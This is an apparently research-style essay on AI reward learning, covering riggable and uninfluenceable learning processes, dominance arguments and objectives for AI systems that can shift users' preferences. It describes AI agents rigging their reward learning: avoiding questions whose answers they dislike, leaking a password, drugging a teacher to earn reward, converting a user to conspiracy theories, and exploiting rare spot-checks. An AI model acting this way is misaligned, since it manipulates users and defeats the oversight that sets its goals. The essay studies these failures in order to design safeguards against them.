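Here w is the probability the agent will then give to the first version if it does A. The second assumption, refinement uncertainty, is that the agent gives positive probability to u₁ and u₂ being different. London and Mohseni prove that if A is currently one of the agent's best acts, the agent's best act after refinement has strictly higher expected utility than its best act before.

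Suppose a robot assigns a utility of 2 to cleaning the kitchen. It could clean the floor or the counters, and it expects to find on reflection that one is worth 3 and the other 1, with each equally likely to be the better job. The average is still 2, as the first assumption requires. But after reflecting, the robot can choose the job worth 3, so refinement raises its expected utility by 1. The general proof works the same way, because the larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average that gives some weight to both.

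London and Mohseni's conclusion is stronger than Good's, which allows free information to be worth nothing. The difference is largely that refinement gives the agent new acts. Before refinement, the agent can choose A but can't control which version it gets, whereas afterwards it can pick the better version. Checking a fixed list of reward functions adds no new acts, and it can be worthless if no answer would change the agent's choice.

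The reflection principle is also a substantial assumption. It excludes an agent that expects reflection to make A look better, on average, than it does now, so the theorem doesn't apply to someone who expects to be talked into a bad idea.

When each refinement imposes a fixed loss on the agent and brings a smaller gain than the last, London and Mohseni show that the agent should keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the loss. If even the first refinement's expected gain is smaller than the loss, the agent should act on its present values.

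London and Mohseni also consider an agent with two values that rank two acts in opposite orders. Refinement may reveal a version of one act that is at least as good as every alternative on both values and strictly better on one. The agent can then choose that version without deciding how much weight each value deserves. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive probability of revealing such a version if the agent's uncertainty allows for one. That probability could be very small, and if refinement reveals no such version, the agent still has to weigh the two values against each other.

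## Can a policy that is worse on every reward function for certain still be chosen?

The check-first policy has poor averages because it scores badly on incorrect functions, but it compensates by scoring well on the correct one. A pointwise-dominated policy cannot compensate this way because, in every state of the world, it scores lower than the dominating policy on every candidate function, including the correct one. An agent that maximises value will therefore never choose a pointwise-dominated policy, as long as the correct function depends only on the state.

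To prove this, suppose that policy A dominates policy B pointwise, and let R_s again be the function that is correct in state s. The difference in value is

$$V(A)-V(B)=\sum_s P(s)\Big[R_s\big(h(A,s)\big)-R_s\big(h(B,s)\big)\Big].$$

Every bracket is positive, because A scores higher than B on every candidate in state s, including R_s. A weighted average of positive numbers is positive, so A has the higher value under every prior. This holds even if the agent never learns which function is correct. In the detour example, each bracket is 1, so the ask policy's value is 1 higher than the detour policy's.

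The proof also works if the state only makes some functions more probable than others. Each bracket then becomes an average over the candidates,

$$\sum_R P(R\mid s)\Big[R\big(h(A,s)\big)-R\big(h(B,s)\big)\Big],$$

which is positive for the same reason. But the weights P(R | s) must be the same for both policies. If the agent's behaviour helps to determine which function is correct, A's score may come from one function and B's from another, and A's lead on each function separately no longer settles which policy has the higher value.

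### When an action settles which function is correct

In the main example from the post where Armstrong described the check-first policy, the agent acts once, choosing a₀ or a₁. Taking a₀ makes R₀ the correct reward function, and taking a₁ makes R₁ correct. Bold marks each action's score on the reward function it makes correct.

| | a₀ | a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | **2** | 3 |
| R₁ | 0 | **1** |

Action a₁ scores one point higher than a₀ on both reward functions. Nothing is random, so a₁ has guaranteed dominance as well as pointwise dominance. The agent still takes a₀, because a₀ has a value of 2 and a₁ has a value of 1. Switching from a₁ to a₀ loses one point on either function, but it also replaces R₁ with R₀, which gives either action two more points than R₁ does.

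Armstrong and colleagues give a version about a child who cannot decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother is certain to say "banker" and the father is certain to say "doctor". Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1. Asking the mother lowers the reward by one point on both functions.

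| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker function | **9** | 10 |
| Doctor function | 0 | **1** |

The child asks the mother and gets 9 instead of 1, although asking the father scores higher on both reward functions. The calculation of value is correct, but it leaves open whether the fault lies in the child's objective or in the appeal to dominance.

A harmless learning process can acquire this defect through a small change in what the agent can do. *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting users to the secret part of a forum if they are entitled to enter. The bot checks this by asking for a password. While it can only check passwords, it has no influence over who is entitled. Once it can write to users, it has a reason to tell them the password while nominally asking for it.

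People's answers can also depend on how they are asked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an algorithm infers a person's reward function from their choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes interfaces designed to change which stretch people say they prefer without changing their underlying reward function. The purpose was benign, since the interfaces were meant to make the answers fit the model of preference that the algorithm assumes. But an agent that controlled the interface, and whose learning process treated the answers as final, could use the same kind of influence to get a reward function that was easy to satisfy.

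An agent may also avoid finding out what it should do. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a deliberately absurd example from a comedy sketch. An agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it assigns a probability of one half to each being the right thing to do. It can ask which is right, and it already knows the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a value of 1. If it doesn't ask, causing three deaths has an expected value of ½ · 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

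Good's theorem does not apply to this agent, because the agent already knows what answer it would hear and so would learn nothing from it. Asking would only change its goal. If the agent could make three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask, and Armstrong notes that it would give up some utility to do so.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

One way to prevent such behaviour is to stop the agent from pushing the learning in any particular direction. A Bayesian agent's expected later probability for any fact equals its present one. Armstrong proposed the same rule for the probability that a reward function is correct and called it "conservation of expected ethics". Under this rule, asking a question can still move that probability from one half to 0 or 1, but no action can change its expected later value.

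Armstrong and colleagues turned this idea into a formal definition. For each complete history hₙ, they average the candidate functions, weighting each one by the probability that the learning process gives it:

$$e(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n)\,R.$$

The result is itself a reward function. The learning process is *unriggable* if, from every partial history hₘ, the expected result

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi)\,e(h_n)$$

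is the same for every policy π. Otherwise, it is *riggable*.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if there are probabilities P(R | s), which depend only on the state of the world, such that for every complete history

$$P(R\mid h_n)=\sum_s P(R\mid s)\,P(s\mid h_n).$$

The history then matters only as evidence about the state. The agent's expected later probability for each state equals its present one, so averaging the right-hand side over all the complete histories that might follow hₘ gives the sum of P(R | s)P(s | hₘ) over the states. This sum does not depend on the policy, so every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

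The child's rule of adopting the first answer can have any of these properties, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| Belief about the parents | Learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

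If all four combinations are equally likely, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent and cannot shift the odds by choosing whom to ask. The process is still influenceable. In one of the four states, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of the banker function, so that function would have to be correct in every state that fits her answer, including this one. By the same reasoning about the father, the doctor function would have to be correct in this state, and no single assignment of functions to states can meet both requirements.

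It can be hard to tell by inspection whether an agent is really learning. *Learning and manipulating learning* adapts the puzzle in which one guard always lies and another always tells the truth to an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If the AI immediately asks a guard at random and treats the answer as true, its learning process is uninfluenceable, even though the answer may be a lie. The apparently better process of first identifying the honest guard and then believing only that guard can be manipulated. An AI that expected an unwelcome answer could put off asking, or take control of the guard before it became certain which one was honest.

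### What an unriggable process rules out

Armstrong and colleagues prove (Proposition 6) that if the learning process is unriggable, a policy that maximises value never sacrifices reward with certainty. No other policy has guaranteed dominance over it, either at the start or from any later point.

The idea of the proof is to draw a line for each function. If A has guaranteed dominance over B, then for every candidate R there is a number g(R) below A's worst score and above B's best. Whichever function turns out to be correct, A scores above its line and B scores below it. Suppose that the agent's policy cannot change the expected probability p_R of any function. Then

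$$V(A)>\sum_R p_R\,g(R)>V(B),$$

so B does not maximise value.

In the one-step example, the lines could be at 2.5 for R₀ and 0.5 for R₁. Action a₀ scores 2, below the line for R₀, and a₁ scores 1, above the line for R₁. The proof fails because each action puts all the weight on a different line.

The formal definition of an unriggable process is slightly weaker than the proof requires. It requires only that the average reward function stay fixed, but different mixtures of candidates can have the same average. The following example, constructed to show this, has four candidate functions, a fair coin and two actions. Bold marks the function that the process makes correct.

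| | Left, heads | Left, tails | Right, heads | Right, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | **0** | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| R₂ | 10 | **0** | −1 | −1 |
| R₃ | 5 | 5 | **4** | −6 |
| R₄ | 5 | 5 | −6 | **4** |

The average of R₁ and R₂ equals the average of R₃ and R₄ in every column, so the process meets the formal definition. Going left has guaranteed dominance on all four functions, but its value is 0, while going right has a value of 4. The published proof extends g from the candidates to their mixtures, which is impossible here because the lines for R₁ and R₂ lie below 0 and those for R₃ and R₄ lie above 4. Proposition 6 therefore needs an extra assumption, either that no policy changes the expected probability of any candidate or that no two different mixtures of candidates coincide. The second assumption always holds when there are only two distinct candidates, as in the other examples here.

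With the same qualification, by Theorem 7 of Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process is riggable if and only if there is some *relabelling* of its reward functions under which the policy with the highest value sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another but leaves the learning process unchanged. It must preserve mixtures, so an even mixture of two functions becomes an even mixture of their replacements. In the example of the child, the parents would give the same answers, but "banker" and "doctor" would reward different things than before.

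To show that riggability allows sacrifice, the proof constructs a relabelling. If a process is riggable, there must be some point at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions. The relabelling replaces the function expected after a with one that scores 1 if the agent takes a and 2 if it takes a′. It replaces the function expected after a′ with one that scores −1 if the agent takes a and 0 if it takes a′. Both replacements score 0 on histories that include neither action at that point. The agent takes a because a has a value of 1 and a′ has a value of 0, even though a′ scores one point higher than a on both replacements. These are the scores from Armstrong's one-step example with 1 subtracted from each.

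"Relabelling" understates this change. Armstrong and colleagues describe it as injective, meaning that no two functions get the same replacement, but the map in their proof sends every function onto a single line and can give different functions the same replacement. The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent with a riggable process will sacrifice reward on the functions it actually has. If asking the mother carried no penalty, the child would lose no reward on either function by asking her, although the process would be just as riggable. Changing only the rewards can make the same process lead to a certain loss.

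### Exploiting an unriggable process

An agent that cannot change the probability of each reward function may still be able to change which function goes with which circumstances. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black. Normally, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, however, it can swap the reward functions for white and black without swapping sides, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each function has a probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

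An agent that learned by questioning people could similarly build a machine that predicted which answer each person was about to give and rewired that person to give the opposite one. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, they would still be equally likely afterwards, so the rewiring would not violate conservation of expected ethics.

Armstrong had already found a gap in that rule in 2015. In his modified version of the cake example, the agent can make three of the easier thing or one of the harder thing, but it will learn only later which is easier. A reliable source is ready to tell it that the harder one is right. If the agent listens, it will make one of the harder thing, for a value of 1, and if it doesn't, it will make three of the easier thing, for an expected value of 1.5. It therefore refuses to listen, even though each option has a probability of one half of being right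 whether or not it listens. Armstrong fixed this by requiring the rule to hold given any fact, such as "cake is easy", and not only on average.

Proposition 6 excludes only guaranteed dominance. An agent with an unriggable process can still choose a policy that another policy dominates pointwise, as a second constructed example shows. The agent chooses a or b, and a fair coin lands heads or tails. Whichever way the coin lands, b scores one point less than a on each reward function. If the agent chooses a, R₁ is correct on heads and R₂ on tails. If it chooses b, R₂ is correct on heads and R₁ on tails. Each cell gives a's score and then b's, with scores on the correct reward function in bold.

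| a / b | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | **0** / −1 | 10 / **9** |
| R₂ | 10 / **9** | **0** / −1 |

Each reward function is correct with probability one half under either action, so the process is unriggable. Action a dominates b pointwise, but the agent takes b because b has a value of 9 and a has a value of 0. The dominance isn't guaranteed, because a's worst score on each function (0) is below b's best (9).

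The covariance formula gives the same values. Action a has a fixed-reward expectation of 5 on each function, and its covariances sum to −5. Action b has a fixed-reward expectation of 4 on each, and its covariances sum to 5. The agent gets this covariance by fitting the function to what will happen anyway, whereas in the check-first example it came from fitting the agent's behaviour to the function. Both kinds of covariance count the same way in the formula.

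### The hidden equivalent

This example seems to conflict with Theorem 4 of Armstrong and colleagues, which shows that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent. Every observation has the same probability in both processes, and every complete history leads to the same average reward function, so each policy has the same value in both. But with an uninfluenceable process, a policy can never have a higher value than one that pointwise dominates it. Since b has a higher value than a, a's pointwise dominance over b must disappear in the equivalent process.

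*why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* uses a ghost to explain the equivalence. In this version, the parents have no opinions of their own, and a ghost has already decided which career the child should take. The ghost possesses whichever parent the child asks and announces its decision through them. The child's observations have the same probabilities as before, but the ghost's decision is now a fact that the child can discover but not change.

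A ghost can control the coin in the same way. It chooses R₁ or R₂ with equal probability before the agent acts. If it chooses R₁, it makes the coin land heads after a and tails after b. If it chooses R₂, it does the reverse. In both cases, a scores 0 on the ghost's function and b scores 9. The original table compared a and b with the coin held fixed. With the ghost, the function is fixed and the coin's result depends on the action, so a no longer scores higher than b in each state.

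The proof of Theorem 4 reaches the same result without a ghost. Its states specify what the agent would observe after each possible sequence of actions, and its reward functions can include mixtures with negative weights. Applied to the coin, the construction gives four equally likely states:

| Coin after a, after b | Correct function | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | ½R₁ + ½R₂ | 5 | 4 |
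| Heads, tails | 3/2 R₁ − ½R₂ | −5 | 14 |
| Tails, heads | 3/2 R₂ − ½R₁ | −5 | 14 |
| Tails, tails | ½R₁ + ½R₂ | 5 | 4 |

The scores average 0 for a and 9 for b, as before. When the coin lands heads after a, the first two states are equally likely, and their reward functions average to R₁, as in the original process. Action a still scores one point more than b, but only in the states where the coin lands the same way after both actions.

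In the original example, the action did not affect how the coin fell, so the states in which it does are fictitious. Armstrong and colleagues accept such "impossible" environments in their construction. In one variant of the parents example, both parents write down their answers before the child chooses whom to ask, and the child then sees both. The equivalent process needs 16 environments, and in 12 of them the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. The equivalence therefore holds exactly for values, but it doesn't show that an agent with an unriggable process is learning a fact about its actual world.

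An unriggable process that is influenceable is also fragile. *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives an example in which the child finds one parent's diary before asking either of them. The diary probably indicates that this parent is more likely than the other to say "banker", so the child can steer the result by choosing whom to ask. If the process were uninfluenceable, the diary would be evidence about the correct reward function, whichever parent the child then asked.

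The same thing happens if the agent sees the coin before acting. If the coin shows heads, taking a will make R₁ correct, for a score of 0, and taking b will make R₂ correct, for a score of 9, so the agent still takes b. The process is now riggable and a's dominance is guaranteed, because each action can have only one outcome.

### Agents on a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues also tested these problems on the banker-and-doctor grid described earlier, where the mother stands two squares from the start and the father one. If the agent goes to the money or the stethoscope without asking either parent, each reward function keeps a probability of one half.

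The experiments compared two kinds of agent. The *standard* agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The *counterfactual* agent adopts the reward function the mother would name, whether or not it asks her. Both agents were judged by taking the mother's answer as the truth, and Q-learning was run 1,000 times for each setup. The two agents behaved alike in the earlier version, where the parents always agree and the two answers are equally likely, but they learned different policies in the other three setups.

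| What the parents will say | Standard agent's policy | Its own estimate of its value | Its true value | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and act on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

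In the first setup, the standard agent knows from the start what the mother will say. But its learning process gives full weight to the banker function only once she has said it, so the agent spends five turns going to her and back to the money. The counterfactual agent takes the money in one turn. The pointless question costs the standard agent 0.4 on both functions, so it sacrifices reward with certainty. (It could also have asked the father, but he would have made the doctor function correct.)

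In the second setup, the agent refuses to ask, as in the cake example. Both parents would say "doctor", and the agent would get at most 0.7 if it asked the father. By asking nobody, it keeps half its weight on the banker function and expects ½ · 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 from taking the money, but it gets −0.1 on the doctor function.

In the third setup, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It averages 5.2 when the parents agree, but when they disagree it goes to the wrong square and gets −0.3. The two cases are equally likely, so its true value is 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks further to ask the mother and gets 5.0.

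The size of that last loss depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as right, but the loss in the first setup does not, because going straight to the money is better on both reward functions. The grid is small enough to work out all the best policies by hand, so the training runs mainly show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds them from experience, without being programmed to avoid or repeat a question.

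### Using what would have happened

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general fix. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If they wrote it an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it is, but if they will write it in an hour, the agent can write it instead. Armstrong and colleagues propose a third instruction: maximise the function that *would have been* written in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

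To apply the idea to any learning process, the designer chooses a default policy π₀. In each state, the correct function is the one that the process would have produced if the agent had followed π₀:

$$P(R\mid s)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi_0,s)\,P(R\mid h_n).$$

These probabilities depend on the state and on a fixed default, but not on what the agent does, so the new process is uninfluenceable and the proof for pointwise dominance applies again. In the coin example, if the default is a, then R₁ is correct on heads and R₂ on tails, whatever the agent does. Action a then has a value of 0 and b a value of −1. If the default is b, the values are 10 and 9. The agent takes a in both cases, but the default reverses which function is correct on each side of the coin, so it could matter a great deal in other problems.

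Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic repair, which adds a correcting function after each action so that the expected reward function cannot shift. This repair makes a riggable process unriggable but not necessarily uninfluenceable, and the corrected functions may have negative weights. The coin example shows why being unriggable is a weaker safeguard than being uninfluenceable.

The default policy can be poor by ordinary standards and still work well. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that is meant to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later sell drinks. It earns reward for serving people with wristbands and loses reward for serving people without them. The designers penalise it for wrong wristbands, but staff check only one guest in a hundred, so the robot gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks.

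In the repaired version, the reward depends on whether a guest *would have had* a wristband if the robot had always checked identity documents. Only adults would have had one, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults. Following the default would earn the robot an expected reward of −1, because it would lose a point for each check and then serve drinks at random. The designers need the default only to define the correct reward function.

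However, the repair takes control away from people in the actual world. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that it doesn't help if the designers want a person's real decision about a wristband, rather than a hypothetical one, to direct the robot. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking one.

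An uninfluenceable process also doesn't stop the agent from manipulating people for other reasons. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a reward function that measures how much the agent's teacher smiles. If the process always gives this function probability 1, the agent cannot influence which function is correct, but it can still raise its reward by drugging the teacher. The commenter would therefore add constraints that treat the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment. The objection does not affect the proof about pointwise dominance, which concerns only how well the agent does on the correct function, however bad that function is.

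There may also be no suitable fact for the agent to learn. A commenter on *uninfluenceable agents* describes an optimistic view of human values, in which a person's true values already exist when the agent starts and a sensible learning process treats them as a fact about the starting state. On the pessimistic view, people construct their values by reflecting over time. The commenter thinks that many narrow values, such as wanting to have a nice time now, probably exist at the start, but that preferences about the distant future probably don't exist in enough detail to act on. To learn those preferences, an agent would need to take part in the reflection or predict it, and its designers would have to decide which influences on the result were acceptable.

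## Is a dominated choice irrational when the choice settles which function is correct?

In Armstrong's one-step example, a₁ scores higher than a₀ on both reward functions, but the agent takes a₀ because doing so makes the function with the higher scores the correct one. Choosing this dominated option isn't necessarily a mistake, because dominance reasoning applies only when the choice doesn't affect which function is correct.

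### When dominance reasoning works

Joyce illustrates the condition in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) with a driver who parks in a rough neighbourhood. A stranger offers to "protect" the car for $10. The driver has heard that people who refuse come back to a smashed windscreen, which costs $400 to replace, while people who pay find their cars intact.

| | Windscreen smashed | Windscreen intact |
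|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$410 | −$10 |
| Refuse | −$400 | $0 |

The driver should pay, even though refusing saves $10 in each column and so dominates paying. Refusing leads to the left column and paying leads to the right one, so the driver is choosing between losing $400 and losing $10. More generally, let r be the probability of damage if the driver refuses and s the probability if the driver pays. Paying is better when 400(r − s) is more than 10, that is, when paying lowers the probability of damage by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the choice doesn't affect the probability of damage, r equals s, so the dominance argument is sound and refusing is better, however likely the damage is.

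The driver can avoid the mistake by using states that the choice cannot affect. The stranger may be disposed to smash every windscreen, none, or only those of people who refuse to pay. In the last case, paying costs $10 and refusing costs $400, so refusing no longer dominates. A state of the world that includes how the environment will respond to each action is already unaffected by the choice. But if the learning process is influenceable, such a state still doesn't settle which reward function is correct.

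Decision theorists disagree about what kind of independence the condition requires. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone, whatever the opaque box contains. Evidential decision theorists reject this as an argument for taking both boxes because a person's choice is evidence about what the experimenter put in the opaque box. Causal decision theorists accept it because the choice cannot change the contents. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* gives Gibbard and Harper's causal version of the condition, in which a state is independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold after one exactly when it would hold after the other.

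The two schools agree about the parked car, because refusing causes the damage. They also agree about Armstrong's example, where the action causes a function to become correct.

### How reward functions differ from windscreens

Armstrong's example has the same form as the driver's problem if the columns show which function becomes correct.

| | R₀ becomes correct | R₁ becomes correct |
|---|---|---|
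| a₀ | 2 | 0 |
| a₁ | 3 | 1 |

Action a₀ leads to the left column and a₁ leads to the right one, so the agent is choosing between 2 and 1. On this reading, taking a₀ is as sensible as paying the stranger, and anyone who objects that a₁ dominates a₀ is reasoning like the driver who refuses to pay.

But every amount in the driver's table comes from one utility function, and by that function paying $10 to keep the windscreen intact is better than losing $400. The reward table uses a different function in each column, and a₀ scores one point lower than a₁ on both. In return for that point, an agent that chooses a₀ gets a change in which function is correct.

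Shifting the scores of one function shows the difference. Suppose R₀ gave every history 2 points less. It would still rank all histories in the same order and by the same margins, but a₀ would now have a value of 0 and a₁ a value of 1, so the agent would take a₁. Subtracting a constant from the driver's utilities would not change the driver's choice. The shift in R₀ would also make no difference if the agent could not affect the probability p₀ that R₀ is correct, since every policy would lose the same 2p₀. An agent that can affect this probability has to compare a score of 2 on one function with a score of 1 on another, and how each function ranks histories provides no basis for that comparison.

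A defender of the agent could reply that it does have a single utility function, because the value formula combines the candidates into one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that any rule that scores whole histories in which reward functions change has an equivalent with one fixed reward function, provided that the agent's state records the history so far. The agent is therefore consistent, and its low scores on R₀ and R₁ separately do not make it irrational. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, this rewriting doesn't help anyone decide which rule to use, so the agent's designers still need a reason to want the combined function maximised.

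### The case against the objective

Armstrong and colleagues think the designers have no such reason. Their causal diagram of an influenceable process has a path from the agent's policy, through the history, to the reward function. They want an uninfluenceable process, which has no such path. The purpose of learning a reward function is to find out what the agent should do, and a function the agent has made correct provides no information about that. They write that choosing a career by choosing which parent to ask is "not really a 'learning' process at all".

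This argument is strong when "correct" refers to what the designers intended before the agent acted. If they wanted clean floors, they gain nothing when the robot arranges to be scored on cooking. The argument is weaker when the function describes a person whose preferences change, because the later preferences need not be a mistaken account of the earlier ones.

A second argument against a₀ is that the agent would regret it. Taking a₀ makes R₀ the correct function, and on R₀, a₁ would have scored 3 instead of 2. An agent that takes a₁ has no such regret, since a₀ would have scored 0 on R₁. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016), notes that Armstrong's rule against predictable shifts in values is roughly what the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls weak desire reflection.

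Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues against Arntzenius that an agent can rationally choose an action she knows she will later regret. On his view, rationality requires only that she maximise causal expected utility given her evidence about the effects of her acts. This weakens the argument from regret, but it doesn't show that choosing a₀ is rational, because Joyce's standard presupposes a utility function and the dispute about a₀ is over which function that should be.

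Armstrong had also proposed a way to let an agent's values change without giving it a reason to interfere. The agent maximises u until a signal tells it to maximise v. When the signal arrives, its objective becomes

$$v-E(v\mid u\to v)+E(u\mid u\to u),$$

plus a constant from earlier changes. The first expectation is what the agent expects to score on v after the change. The second is what it would have expected on u if the signal had failed, which the designers arrange to have a tiny chance of happening. The agent thus loses whatever it stood to gain from an easier function and receives compensation for the old one. It has no reason to encourage the change or to prevent it.

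The compensation removes the comparison of levels that led the agent to choose a₀. It also means that, before the change, the agent gives no weight to the values it will have later. Armstrong accepts that such an agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain on its present function. He calls this a feature of the design, though possibly an undesirable one.

### How much later preferences should count

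Philosophers have asked the same question about people. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers someone who would prefer to be single if they married and to be married if they stayed single. Bykvist argues that how a person would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what they prudentially ought to do.

In Armstrong's example, this principle removes the score of a₁ on R₀ and the score of a₀ on R₁, because each measures an action by the standards of someone who didn't take it. The dominance comparison depends on those two scores. Without them, a₀ has only its score of 2 on R₀, and a₁ has only its score of 1 on R₁. This is probably the best argument for a₀, but it works only if the two remaining scores measure the same thing, such as how well a life goes for the person who leads it.

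Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. If the weights on R₀ and R₁ are fixed, a₁ always scores one point higher than a₀. Action a₀ can score higher only if the weights depend on which self the choice brings into existence, so whether a₀ can be the better choice depends largely on whether a self that never exists should count.

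L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes a difficulty that arises earlier, when a person tries to assign values to the outcomes. Before an experience such as becoming a parent, they may be unable to do this because they can't tell what it will be like or what they will come to care about. Armstrong's agent avoids the problem because it knows every candidate function in advance.

### Eight objectives for changing preferences

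Carroll and colleagues apply this question to AI systems that influence their users. In their model, a person's *cognitive state* includes everything that affects how they evaluate events, and each state has a reward function. The system's actions can change the person's cognitive state.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob's original reward function gives 10 for each step in which he is left alone and −100 for each step in which he is shown the theories. Once he believes them, his function gives −100 for being left alone and 100 for being shown the theories. If each step is scored by the function Bob has at that moment, showing him the theories for three steps totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone totals 30. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so showing him the theories scores higher only over three or more steps.

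The second example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if being one would not make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. The following table gives the policy each objective recommends, assuming Bob does not yet believe the theories.

| Objective | Function that scores each step | Bob | Derek |
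|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's function at that step | Convert | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The function they end up with | Convert | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial reward | The function they start with | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | The functions they would have had without the system | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | Their function at that step, with no influence on how it develops | Leave alone | Leave alone |
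| Myopic reward | Their present function, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged reward | One function that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every function they could come to have | Leave alone | Leave alone |

An agent optimizing the final-reward objective behaves like Armstrong's agent and would also take the dominated action in the one-step example. Carroll and colleagues think training language models on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this objective, because a model can raise its score by persuading the rater. They compare recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to the real-time objective, and show that an agent optimizing that objective can also reject a policy that is best under every function.

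A defender of real-time reward could say that converting Bob is right if his numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires adding utilities over time and comparing them between different selves, and philosophers dispute both steps. The original Bob also cannot protect himself by reporting a larger penalty, because the converted Bob could then report a larger reward, and neither would have a reason to stop.

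Scoring everything by the initial function avoids that contest but can lock in a person's initial preferences. If Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing them and will restore the belief if he changes his mind. The system can also change a person against their later wishes, as it does with Derek.

The natural-shifts objective allows for the changes a person would have undergone anyway. It is closely related to the counterfactual method of Armstrong and colleagues, with inaction as the default policy. Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so an assistant pursuing this objective also pushes him into poetry.

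ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' proposal for influence that nobody could object to. UD stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires a policy's expected score to be at least as high as that of doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one for which no other passing policy scores at least as high under every function and higher under at least one. ParetoUD therefore never selects a₀ when a₁ is available, since a₁ would pass whenever a₀ did.

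The same rule would reject Armstrong's check-first policy, because doing nothing has expected dominance over it. A rule that protects every possible Bob would therefore stop the robot from asking its owner a useful question. Carroll and colleagues don't propose the rule for that problem. They consider functions that a person may actually come to hold, whereas only one of the check-first agent's functions is correct.

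ParetoUD is also very cautious. In Bob's case, the only policy it permits is doing nothing. But in another example it permits a system to make a man more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water, because this scores at least as well as leaving him alone under each of his possible reward functions.

Perhaps no formula can tell good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that can nudge Diana off the couch. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but wants them once she has energy. The scores and transitions are the same as in Bob's case, so any objective that uses only these must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. To distinguish the cases, the designers would have to add information about how each change came about, or make a moral judgement about which state deserves more authority.

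### Proposals from 2026

More recent work has tended to propose limits on how AI systems influence preferences instead of naming one correct reward function. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry about lock-in to whole societies, which widely used assistants could anchor to values that would otherwise have changed if they follow people's past preferences. It cites Kanwal and Tran's (2026) argument that alignment should be about regulating how AI systems influence the way preferences develop.

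*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit of this kind, based on the distance between the preferences expected under a system's policy and those expected under a baseline policy. It limits both the total divergence over a period and the shift in any single step. Setting the limit on total divergence to zero comes close to the constrained real-time objective, while a higher limit allows for teaching and therapy.

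The allowance is easier to apply than a ban on all influence, but distance alone doesn't distinguish Diana's trainer from Bob's conversion. The allowance can also rule out the better action. If the baseline in Armstrong's example is a₀ and the distance from R₀ to R₁ exceeds the allowance, the agent is not allowed to take a₁, even though a₁ scores higher on both functions.

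## Does being probably right excuse a lower expected value?

Checking first is the right choice in Armstrong's example because it raises the expected score on the correct reward function. If an agent cannot check, maximising the function that is more likely to be correct may be a mistake, even when the agent is fairly sure of it, because the agent may lose far more if it is wrong than it gains if it is right.

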